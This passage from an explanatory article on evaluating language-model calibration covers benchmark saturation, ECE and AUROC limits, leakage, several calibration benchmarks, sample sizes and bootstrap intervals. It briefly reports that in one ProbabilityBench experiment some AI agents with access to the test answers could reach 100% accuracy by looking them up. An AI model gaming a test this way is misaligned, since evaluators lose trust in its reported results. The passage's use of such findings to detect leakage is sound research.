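| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Four options | 25% | 94% (February 2026) | 12 | Nearly |
| SciBench | Several hundred | Number with a unit | About 0 | 43% (2024) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 24% multiple choice, the rest short answers | At most 5% | 55% (December 2026) | 1,130 | No |
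| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | Up to ten options | About 10% | 91% (June 2026) | 1,080 | Nearly |
| LSAT-AR | 230 | Five options | 20% | At least 95% (2025) | 12 or fewer | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | Mixed | Varies by task | 93% (2024) | 450 | Nearly |

These scores come from different testers, who used different prompts and sometimes allowed tools, so they show only roughly how much room for improvement is left. The MMLU-Pro figure comes from the benchmark tracker CodeSOTA, and the Humanity's Last Exam figure comes from Scale AI. Most of the others come from the developers themselves. The TriviaQA score is for a mid-sized model and the SciBench score is for an early version of GPT-4, so today's best models probably score much higher on both.

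Leading models now make too few mistakes on the older mathematics benchmarks for a good measure of their calibration, and the harder benchmarks are also becoming too easy. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22% of one part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard original problems. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

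The same paper on proofs distinguishes two kinds of saturation. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score about 95% or more. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%, and their scores no longer separate them. A benchmark's usefulness for measuring calibration depends on the accuracy of the model being tested. GSM8K is useless for a frontier model but may still suit a small one that gets a third of the problems wrong.

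Factual benchmarks have kept a better mixture of right and wrong answers, perhaps because a model can't work out an obscure date by reasoning for longer. Models still get hundreds of questions wrong on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience produces thousands of misses, but its index penalises wrong answers and not abstentions, without using numerical confidence. The index can therefore show whether a model abstains sensibly, but not whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

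In science, GPQA Diamond has too few questions to measure the calibration of the best models well. If a model misses only twelve questions, there are too few errors for a useful reliability diagram, and random guesses are right a quarter of the time. The full GPQA has 448 questions, which helps only a little. SciBench uses problems from university textbooks. Their numerical answers make lucky guesses rare, but units make grading harder.

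Among the reasoning sets, MMLU-Pro is large enough that a model with 91% accuracy still gets about 1,080 questions wrong, which is enough to compare calibration across subjects. But as accuracy rises, faulty answer keys account for a larger share of the apparent errors. BIG-Bench Hard is also large, but its 23 tasks have different numbers of answer options, so a pooled calibration score mixes tasks with different chance levels.

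### Why ECE says little at 98% accuracy

Suppose five models each get 490 of 500 questions right and differ only in their confidence.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.108 | 1 |

The third model assigns 100% confidence to every answer, including its ten mistakes, but its ECE is only 0.02. At 98% accuracy, this is the highest ECE possible for a model that is never underconfident in any bin, because such a model's ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which is at most 1 − 0.98. At 60% accuracy, 100% confidence in every answer would give an ECE of 0.40. A higher ECE than 0.02 at 98% accuracy must involve underconfidence, which is usually the less dangerous error. The last model has the worst ECE in the table, but a user could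 find all of its mistakes.

The difference between the best and worst overconfident models is also too small to measure. Roelofs and colleagues found that reliably detecting a calibration error of 0.02 takes more than 10,000 answers.

AUROC doesn't have this limitation, but ten wrong answers are too few to estimate it well. If the true value is 0.75, the standard error is roughly 0.06 to 0.09, depending on how the confidences are distributed.

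### Leakage

A model that has seen a question and its answer during training can answer it correctly with justified confidence, even if it can't answer similar questions. Suppose a model has memorized 40% of a benchmark and answers those questions correctly with full confidence. On the rest, it states 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE on the benchmark is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. On new questions of the same kind, its ECE would be 0.20.

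Leakage can also affect questions that aren't in the training data word for word. LifeEval, for example, is based on public life tables. Benchmark makers have several defences against leakage. AIME has new questions every year. Scale AI and its partners looked for questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They also keep a private set of questions to check for overfitting, but Scale AI doesn't publish results on it. None of these defences is permanent, because once a question is public, it can enter the training data of every later model.

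### The calibration column of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* made calibration error a regular part of a prominent leaderboard. Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reported the root-mean-square calibration error next to the accuracy. In the first results, eight models had accuracies of 2.7% to 13.4% and calibration errors of 73 to 89, on a scale where 100 is the worst. In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* noted that most models still had errors above 70.

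By December 2026 the leader had an error of 39 and the second-placed model an error of 20. Much of this fall would have happened even if models had kept stating near-certainty, because a model that states 100% on every answer has an error of about 100 minus its accuracy, which falls as accuracy rises. The last column of the next table uses this figure for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
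|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first results | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first results (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

The first-placed model is only slightly better calibrated than one that always claims certainty. The second-placed model is much better calibrated, and its mean confidence can't be above 66.5%, because mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the root-mean-square calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy as the second-placed model, but its calibration error is two and a half times as large. This comparison is more informative than the trend over time because accuracy can't explain the difference. However, calibration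 error doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

The way the organisers chose the questions also distorts the first values. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models failed to answer correctly. Multiple-choice questions qualified only if the models did no better on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this test and went on to human review.

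Such a filter can make a calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If an exam keeps only the other 200 and the model repeats its mistakes, its accuracy is 0% and its calibration error is 80 percentage points. Lerch and colleagues described the same problem for forecasts grouped by outcome. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the exam's design partly explains the low accuracies. It also partly explains the calibration errors. Later models weren't used in the filter, so their results are less distorted, although they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

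Later values may not be comparable with these. In September 2026 the organisers updated HLE-Rolling, a continually revised edition of the exam, replacing some easy questions with harder ones. They also launched HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the leaderboards, listed a top accuracy of 60.6% on HLE-Diamond. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 80.2%, missing 198 questions.

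Calibration figures are harder to find for the newest models. On the main leaderboard, Scale AI gives an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error.

### ConfidenceBench

Some researchers have built benchmarks specifically for calibration. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 four-option questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
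- **Precise arithmetic**, in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book.
- **Unknowable facts**, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

The prompt defines confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a random guess. Each of 15 models answered every question three times. If a model refused or gave an unreadable response, the researchers assigned it a random answer with 25% confidence. Dropping these cases would have favoured models that refuse hard questions. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

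The table gives results for five of the models and the volunteer. The last column gives the Brier skill score, where 0 means no better than always predicting the base rate.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
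| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the best Brier score for different reasons. Gemini is right more often, while Claude's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer had the highest skill of the six, but one person can't represent people in general. The difference of 0.002 between the volunteer's Brier score and the best models' is much too small to be meaningful with 200 questions.

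ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the Brier scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and states 25% every time. Five models did worse, including Claude Opus 4.1. That sounds damning, but the guesser would be right on only a quarter of the questions. Claude Opus 4.1 was right on two thirds, and its confidence was better than its own base rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails on either comparison. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly varied with its confidence.

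The unknowable questions may not work as planned. The better models mostly stated 25% confidence on them but were right far more often than that, so either the answer options or general knowledge helped them. The volunteer got 28% right. The researchers describe the models as underconfident here, but the result also suggests that some "unknowable" answers are guessable.

Keeping the questions private protects against leakage but prevents outsiders from checking them. The companies that run the models have also received every question, because the researchers tested all the models through commercial services. The benchmark is most useful for detecting gross calibration failures such as Flash-Lite's. The ECEs near the top of the ranking are close to what a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance on so few questions.

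### ProbabilityBench

Ordinary benchmarks record only whether an answer was right, so an evaluator can't compare a model's stated probability with the true one. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing three small worlds and writing the rules that decide each outcome. The outcomes are whether a paper passes peer review, whether a company defaults on its debt, and whether an AI system is leaking a secret. A model reads a memo containing some of the relevant facts and states the probability of the outcome. The missing facts make the outcome uncertain, but the researchers can calculate its exact probability.

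In the leak world, the secret is one of 26 letters. Half of the time, the AI system writes it at a fixed position in a file name whose letters are otherwise random. The memo reveals only that the secret is among m letters. If the letter at that position is one of them, the chance of seeing that particular letter is 1/m with a leak and 1/26 without one. Leaks and non-leaks are equally likely beforehand, so

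P(leak | memo) = (1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m).

For m = 8 this is 0.765. If the letter isn't one of the m, the probability is 0. The rule isn't in the memo, so the model has to infer it from 25 example memos with known outcomes.

The score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the model's expected logarithmic score minus that of the true probabilities. It is 0 only if the model states the right probability every time. A model that states 0.5 when the true probability is 0.8 scores 0.19.

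Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on 300 new cases per world, with three repetitions. Half were ordinary generative models and half "decision models", which are newer and built for such judgements. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. On peer review, going from no examples to 50 lowered the divergence of a decision model called Jev from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. A model that stated a probability of 0.5 when the true probability was 0.92 would have a divergence of about 0.411.

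Known probabilities also let researchers test the calibration measures themselves. The researchers estimated multicalibration error, the largest error over many groups and bins, for a forecaster that stated the true probabilities. The forecaster's true error is 0, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried. An evaluator who finds some error in one of dozens of groups therefore needs to know how much error chance alone would produce.

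The design also reveals leakage. In a separate experiment, some AI agents had access to the test answers and could reach 100% accuracy by looking them up, which is higher than the best accuracy anyone could expect from the memos. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, average accuracy fell below that limit.

ProbabilityBench measures how well a model estimates probabilities in an unfamiliar world with simple written rules. It doesn't test whether a model can identify its own wrong answers about chemistry or history, so a good score is only weak evidence about calibration on the benchmarks in the first table.

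### Comparing models with people

*GRACE* (2025) uses the format of a quiz competition. Each question is a series of clues, ordered from hard to easy, that all point to the same answer. Teams may answer at any point. A model gives an answer and a confidence after each clue, so a single question shows how its confidence changes as it sees more clues.

The researchers held live contests between people and models, and recorded what share of human teams had answered correctly by each clue. Their measure, CalScore, uses this share to give more weight to early clues. It penalizes a confident wrong answer more when few people know the answer yet, because a human user would then be less likely to notice the mistake. People were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

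Unlike the accuracy adjustments described earlier, this weighting doesn't reward a model for misstating its confidence, because the weight depends on how people did and is the same whether the model is right or wrong. The models' scores do depend on which human teams took part, since a stronger group would answer earlier and change the weights.

### Confidence in proofs

ProofGrid, a 2026 proof benchmark, removes the grader as a source of error because a program checks the results mechanically. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models 15 tasks that involve writing, checking and repairing proofs in a very simple formal language or as plain equations. The problems use abstract symbols, so remembered facts help little.

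ProofGrid also distinguishes models that older benchmarks no longer can. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH-500, but 35%, 49% and 94% respectively on one of ProofGrid's basic proof-writing tasks. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek 3.1 therefore give a good mixture of right and wrong answers on that task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is already close to the maximum score.

The calibration test covers one task, in which a model fills in missing steps in a chain of equations and states its confidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that many models were miscalibrated, mostly overconfident, and concluded that accepting answers above a confidence threshold is unreliable. That conclusion doesn't apply equally to every model, since Claude Opus 4.5 had a small error at the highest confidence level.

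They also found that models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step, then rejected the same step when they were shown it in isolation. A model's confidence in a claim can therefore depend on whether the claim appears inside its own argument, which matters for P(True) and other methods in which a model judges its own work. A single confidence for the whole proof may not reflect the lower confidence the model would give to some of its steps separately.

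### Eighty models on one benchmark

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. They compared three measures of a model's confidence. The first is length-normalized token probability, and the second is the confidence the model states as a number. The third, which they call linguistic verbal uncertainty, is a second model's judgment of how confident the response sounds, based on words such as "probably" and "might".

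Linguistic confidence did best on average, with an ECE and an AUROC about 10% better than the next-best source. Part of its success may be an artefact. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judging model tended to assign low confidence to those responses. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the low scores raised the AUROC even though their wording gave no useful sign of doubt. The researchers checked the judging model only in a small experiment.

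Having 80 models is most useful for comparing metrics. Rankings by ECE and by AUROC had little relation to each other, and almost none for linguistic confidence. This is much better evidence that calibration and discrimination need separate scores than a comparison of two or three models would be. Still, the 80 models aren't independent, because many are different sizes or compressed versions of models from the same few families.

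Tao and colleagues also found that further training after pretraining improved both ECE and AUROC in the Qwen3 family, whereas Müller and colleagues found that such training often ruins token probabilities. Müller and colleagues measured the probability of a single option letter, while Tao and colleagues averaged probabilities over the whole response and excluded responses in the wrong format. A base model may do badly on Tao and colleagues' measure because it follows instructions poorly.

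Their comparison of domains is less secure. AUROC was more than 10% higher on reasoning subjects than on knowledge subjects, whichever source of confidence they used. They counted mathematics, physics, biology and health as reasoning, and law, philosophy, history and psychology as knowledge. Many biology and health questions depend on recall, and philosophy questions can require much reasoning, so another grouping might give a different gap. The comparison also doesn't hold accuracy or difficulty fixed. Adding more models can't solve either problem, because all 80 models answered the same questions in the same format.

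## Choosing metrics and benchmarks for a purpose

The best metric depends on how someone will use the model's confidence. For each of five common purposes, the table lists a main metric, a second metric for problems the main one doesn't detect, and a source for the confidence estimates.

| Purpose | Main metric | Companion | Confidence source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing users a probability | ECE on the users' own kind of question | AUROC | Verbalized confidence |
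| Deferring to a human | Share of questions answered at a fixed error rate | Error rate at the same threshold on new questions | Any source with many distinct values |
| Allocating computation | Squared gap between confidence and the success rate on each question | Share of questions sent to the costlier model | Confidence given before the answer |
| Comparing two models | Brier score on shared questions | Its reliability and resolution parts | Verbalized confidence, with one prompt for both |
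| Tracking one model through training | AUROC | Overconfidence | Whichever source the finished product will use |

### Showing users a probability

Users usually see only verbalized confidence, and they take a stated 80% literally, so answers given with 80% confidence have to be correct 80% of the time. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC complements ECE by measuring how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, which ECE can miss because a model that is right 80% of the time can have an ECE of 0 by saying 80% for every answer.

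The test questions have to resemble the users' own. Molas (2026) makes this point in *Jev can't be calibrated*, about a TypeSafe model, Jev, that chooses among preset options and gives each a probability. TypeSafe advertises these probabilities as calibrated, but Molas objects that Jev gives the same email the same spam probability at every company, although companies receive different mixes of mail. Suppose 70% of the emails that Jev scores at 0.7 are spam at one company. At another, where spam looks the same but the odds of any email being spam are a quarter as high, only 37% of the emails scored at 0.7 would be spam.

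Measurements of Jev fit this objection. Its ECE was 0.068 on decisions by AI agents in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), but its median ECE was 0.157 across the text-labelling tasks in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). Claude models show a similar contrast. In the text-labelling study, the verbalized confidence of Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median ECEs of 0.066 to 0.075. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested agents on question answering, found that models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol routinely stated 90–100% confidence and were right far less often.

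### Deferring to a human

Someone who hands a model's doubtful cases to staff wants to know how much of the work the model can do without exceeding a given error rate. Grimbly points out that this measure is retrospective, because the evaluator chooses the confidence threshold using the same answers that are used to score it. The companion measure therefore applies the threshold to new questions.

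A method that produces few distinct confidence values leaves few thresholds to choose from. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares a trained readout, which produces confidence without writing it out, with three methods that rely on stated numbers. On mathematics, the readout offered 372 usable thresholds and the others 15 to 22. Accuracy on the most confident 80% of questions was 96.2% with the readout and 91.0% to 94.1% with the others. Because a separate model was trained for each method, part of that gap may come from differences in overall accuracy.

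### Allocating computation

In a cascade, a cheap model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how miscalibration undermines this, since an overconfident cheap model gets hard questions wrong without passing them on, and an underconfident one needlessly passes on easy ones.

Suppose a cheap model can answer a question itself or send it to a more expensive model that is right 90% of the time. If a right answer is worth 1 and calling the expensive model costs 0.2, sending a question on is worthwhile only when the cheap model's chance of being right is below 0.7. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Gemma and Vega-27B had almost the same accuracy (0.79 and 0.78), but their mean confidences were 0.98 and 0.51. With a confidence cut-off of 0.7, Gemma would keep nearly every question and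 Vega would probably send most of them on. Both failures are easy to spot from the share of questions sent on.

If the cheap model answers first, the target should be whether that answer is correct, not the success rate.

### Comparing models and tracking training

The Brier score suits a choice between two models because it rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence. Its reliability and resolution components help explain the difference in scores. Recalibration may fix poor reliability but not poor resolution.

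The same reasoning favours AUROC during training, because a developer can correct inflated confidence afterwards but can't recover discrimination lost in training. Overconfidence is worth tracking alongside AUROC, which doesn't detect a general rise in confidence.

Both measures should include questions from a domain that the training left out. Yax and colleagues found that their models' confidence began to track answer consistency early in training and accuracy only later. Only the link with consistency carries over to other domains, so a developer who tested only on questions from the training domains could mistake the later improvement in tracking accuracy for a general one.

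### A comparison of two models from start to finish

Suppose a company is choosing between two mid-sized models, A and B, for questions in all four domains. In a small pilot, each model gets between 40% and 85% right in every domain. The company draws 1,250 new questions at random from each of MATH, TriviaQA, the science subjects of MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench Hard. Because the answer formats differ, it compares the models only within each domain.

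It writes down the following rules before collecting any answers:

1. **Confidence.** Both models get the same prompt, which asks for an answer and then a whole number from 0 to 20 for the chance that the answer is correct. Dai and Wang found that this scale separated right from wrong answers better than 0–100.
2. **Grader.** A rule-based program grades first, and a model grader rechecks the answers it rejects. A person then checks 100 verdicts per model and domain without seeing the confidence or the model's name.
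3. **Refusals.** Each refusal or unreadable reply adds a penalty of 0.25 to the Brier total. ECE and AUROC leave these cases out, and the company publishes their number.
4. **Bins.** Starting from the lowest confidence value, neighbouring values share a bin until it holds at least 250 answers. Any remainder joins the last bin. Answers with the same confidence stay together.
5. **Main result.** This is the difference in Brier score, averaged over the four domains with equal weights so that pooling can't hide errors in one of them.

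Changing the prompt can change the answers as well as the confidence. Grimbly used separate prompts for verbalized confidence and token probability, and on the African-language exam questions the two prompts led to the same option only 73% of the time. The verbalized prompt was less accurate than the token-probability prompt when unreadable replies counted as wrong, but slightly more accurate on questions where both replies were readable.

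Refusals get a penalty of 0.25 so that a model can't get a perfect Brier score by refusing every question. If a refusal counted as a wrong answer with confidence 0, its squared error would be 0. An answer whose stated confidence equals its chance q of being right has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25, so refusing is never better on average than answering with honest confidence.

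### How many questions

To know a bin's accuracy p to within a margin m, with a 95% interval, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent answers. For an accuracy near 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025 = 246. It takes 385 answers if accuracy is near 0.5, and only 73 if it is near 0.95, although the formula is less reliable close to 0 or 1. Halving the margin to 2.5 points multiplies the number by four, to 984 for an accuracy of 0.8.

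Five bins of 246 questions come to 1,230, which is why the company uses 1,250 per domain. Ten bins would take 2,460. Checking a rare confidence value separately takes many more questions per bin. If a model states 0.6 on 5% of questions, collecting 246 such answers takes about 4,920 questions.

### Bootstrap intervals

The margin for a bin's accuracy has a simple formula, but the margins for AUROC or a difference in Brier scores are harder to derive. The bootstrap estimates them by repeatedly resampling the data:

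1. Draw 1,250 questions at random from the domain's 1,250, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score for both models on this draw, and take the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

The evaluator should draw whole questions, each with all its responses. Suppose the company collected five responses to each question, and responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.7. The 6,250 responses would then carry about as much information as 1,645 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, drawing responses individually would give a margin of error of 1.0 percentage point instead of the correct 1.9. Grimbly draws whole questions because each one appears in several languages and with its options in several orders.

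Testing both models on the same draw of questions makes the comparison paired. A hard question tends to raise both models' errors, and taking the difference removes much of this shared variation. Suppose each model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The margin for the difference is 0.014 with 1,250 shared questions, but 0.020 if each model answers a separate set of 1,250. Matching the smaller margin with separate sets would take 2,500 questions per model.

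The bootstrap works less well for ECE because resampling adds chance error to ECE's existing small-sample bias. With 250 answers in each bin at a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of 0.020, while its bootstrap resamples average 0.029. The company therefore bases its decision on the Brier score and publishes ECE next to the value expected from a calibrated model.

### Reading the results

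Suppose the comparison gives these results, with no refusals. A positive difference means that B did better.

| Domain | Brier score, A | Brier score, B | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.142 | 0.150 | −0.008 | ±0.014 |
| Facts | 0.231 | 0.204 | 0.027 | ±0.014 |
| Science | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.007 | ±0.014 |
| Reasoning | 0.165 | 0.171 | −0.006 | ±0.014 |
| Average | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.005 | ±0.007 |

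The main result doesn't distinguish between the models, but model B is clearly better on factual questions. The components of the score may explain why, if we ignore the spread of confidence within each bin.

| Facts | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.240 | 0.231 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 0.244 | 0.204 |

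A is slightly more accurate, but its stated confidence is much less reliable. Perfect recalibration would make the scores nearly equal, at 0.201 and 0.198. A company that shows the stated numbers directly to users has reason to prefer B, but one that can recalibrate has little reason to.

### Choosing after seeing the results

The same data could support different conclusions depending on which benchmarks are reported. Using only facts and science gives an average difference of 0.017 ± 0.010, clearly in B's favor, while leaving out facts puts A very slightly ahead.

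Four domains, five metrics and three confidence sources give 60 possible comparisons between two models. If the models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level would be 95%. Real comparisons overlap, so the chance is lower, but it is still high enough that a single striking result is weak evidence of a real difference. The company can avoid this problem for one main result by naming it in advance. For the four domain results, it can use 98.75% intervals instead of 95% intervals, which widens each margin from 0.014 to 0.018. With these wider intervals, the difference on facts is still distinguishable from zero.

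*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* shows the value of sticking to a stated hypothesis. It predicted that Jev would have a lower calibration error than all 19 language models. Jev's error was lower than that of 16 models but higher than that of the three frontier Claude models, so the paper calls the hypothesis unsupported. The results would have supported a vaguer prediction that Jev would have a lower error than most of the models.

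That study computes its intervals by resampling whole tasks, which suits a claim about how the models would do on new tasks. The intervals run from 0.108 to 0.233 for Jev and from 0.046 to 0.137 for Claude Opus 5. We can't tell from the overlap whether the two models differ. Since both labelled the same tasks, a paired interval for the difference would be more informative.

### What developers report

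Most buyers can't run such a comparison, so they depend on published figures, which rarely include calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine reports on models including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3. The reports give results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a longer list of about two dozen releases by ten developers since GPT-4, including every main Claude generation from 3 to 4.6. It also finds no calibration metrics in any of them.

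Neither survey covers the newest models, so they don't show whether the reports on GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 include calibration scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports abstention and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones on factual questions, but neither measure compares stated confidence with accuracy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the next card as calling the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". That is a judgement about how the model assessed the originality of research ideas in a biology exercise, and it comes without a calibration score.

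Outside researchers have published some of the calibration results missing from developers' reports. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025), written for Scale AI, reported that both models had much lower calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* than earlier models. OpenAI's own report on the two models is one of those in which Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics, so it omits this favourable result.

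### A separate column

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that major leaderboards add a column for it. They also want reviewers to treat a missing score as a methodological flaw, like omitting basic training settings. They argue mainly that reporting calibration would take little extra work, because evaluators already grade each answer on mathematics, short-answer and multiple-choice benchmarks and would only need to collect the model's confidence as well. They attribute the current lack of calibration scores to convention rather than difficulty.

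A column of ECEs alone wouldn't be enough to compare models, because two developers could compute them with different prompts, confidence sources and bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense partly address this by asking evaluators to name the confidence source and by calling for standard prompts and scoring methods.

### A broader notion of calibration

Hu and colleagues support publishing ECE or Brier scores alongside accuracy, but consider these metrics too narrow for systems that also write, simulate people and take actions. They distinguish four kinds of miscalibration.

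| Kind | What should match | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outputs and a distribution set by the prompt | Giving 7 over 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence and correctness | Confidently miscounting the letter r in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The range of outputs and the range of valid ones | Filling stories about a group with the same clichés |
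| Metacognitive | A model's view of its ability and its actual success | Spending a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 |

Only semantic calibration is calibration in the usual sense. The argument for also measuring the other three kinds is that a model can do well on semantic calibration and fail on the others. For example, a model could have an ECE of 0 on trivia and still be useless for drawing random samples. Hu and colleagues want a benchmark suite that covers all four kinds, and agent tests that report calibration alongside task success.

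Hu and colleagues argue that all four failures share an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, and that existing fixes are patches. But they describe their framework as diagnostic and don't claim that miscalibration is the only root cause. The common origin is therefore unproven, and the four may still be separate problems that need separate fixes. The distributional kind also poses a practical difficulty, because someone has to decide what mix of stories or opinions is right. Separate scores for the four would be more useful than a combined score, which would hide where a model fails.

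Hu and colleagues provide evidence against another objection, that better models will fix the problem without special effort. In their study of models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger models accumulated errors during text generation at about the same rate as smaller ones. The study concerns the probabilities of generated text, so it provides little evidence about whether stated confidence in answers is improving.

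### A penalty in the main score

The other option is to change the score that determines the ranking. Readers and developers can ignore a calibration column, but not a penalty for wrong answers in the headline figure. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
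| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer is enough to reverse the order, so the exact penalty hardly matters in this case.

But the penalized score doesn't show how well either model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time. A user who wants to accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right can't tell from the score of −4 whether to trust the model when it states 90% confidence. For that user, a reliability diagram is more useful than a better headline score.

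Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the column and the penalty compatible. The penalty gives developers a reason to reduce confident errors, while the column gives users information for thresholds that the benchmark doesn't use.

If a benchmark publishes the confidence and the grader's verdict for every question, as Grimbly does for each model tested, readers can choose the bins, apply a penalty that fits their application, or run a paired comparison with another model. Benchmarks that keep their questions secret could publish the same file with question numbers in place of the text.
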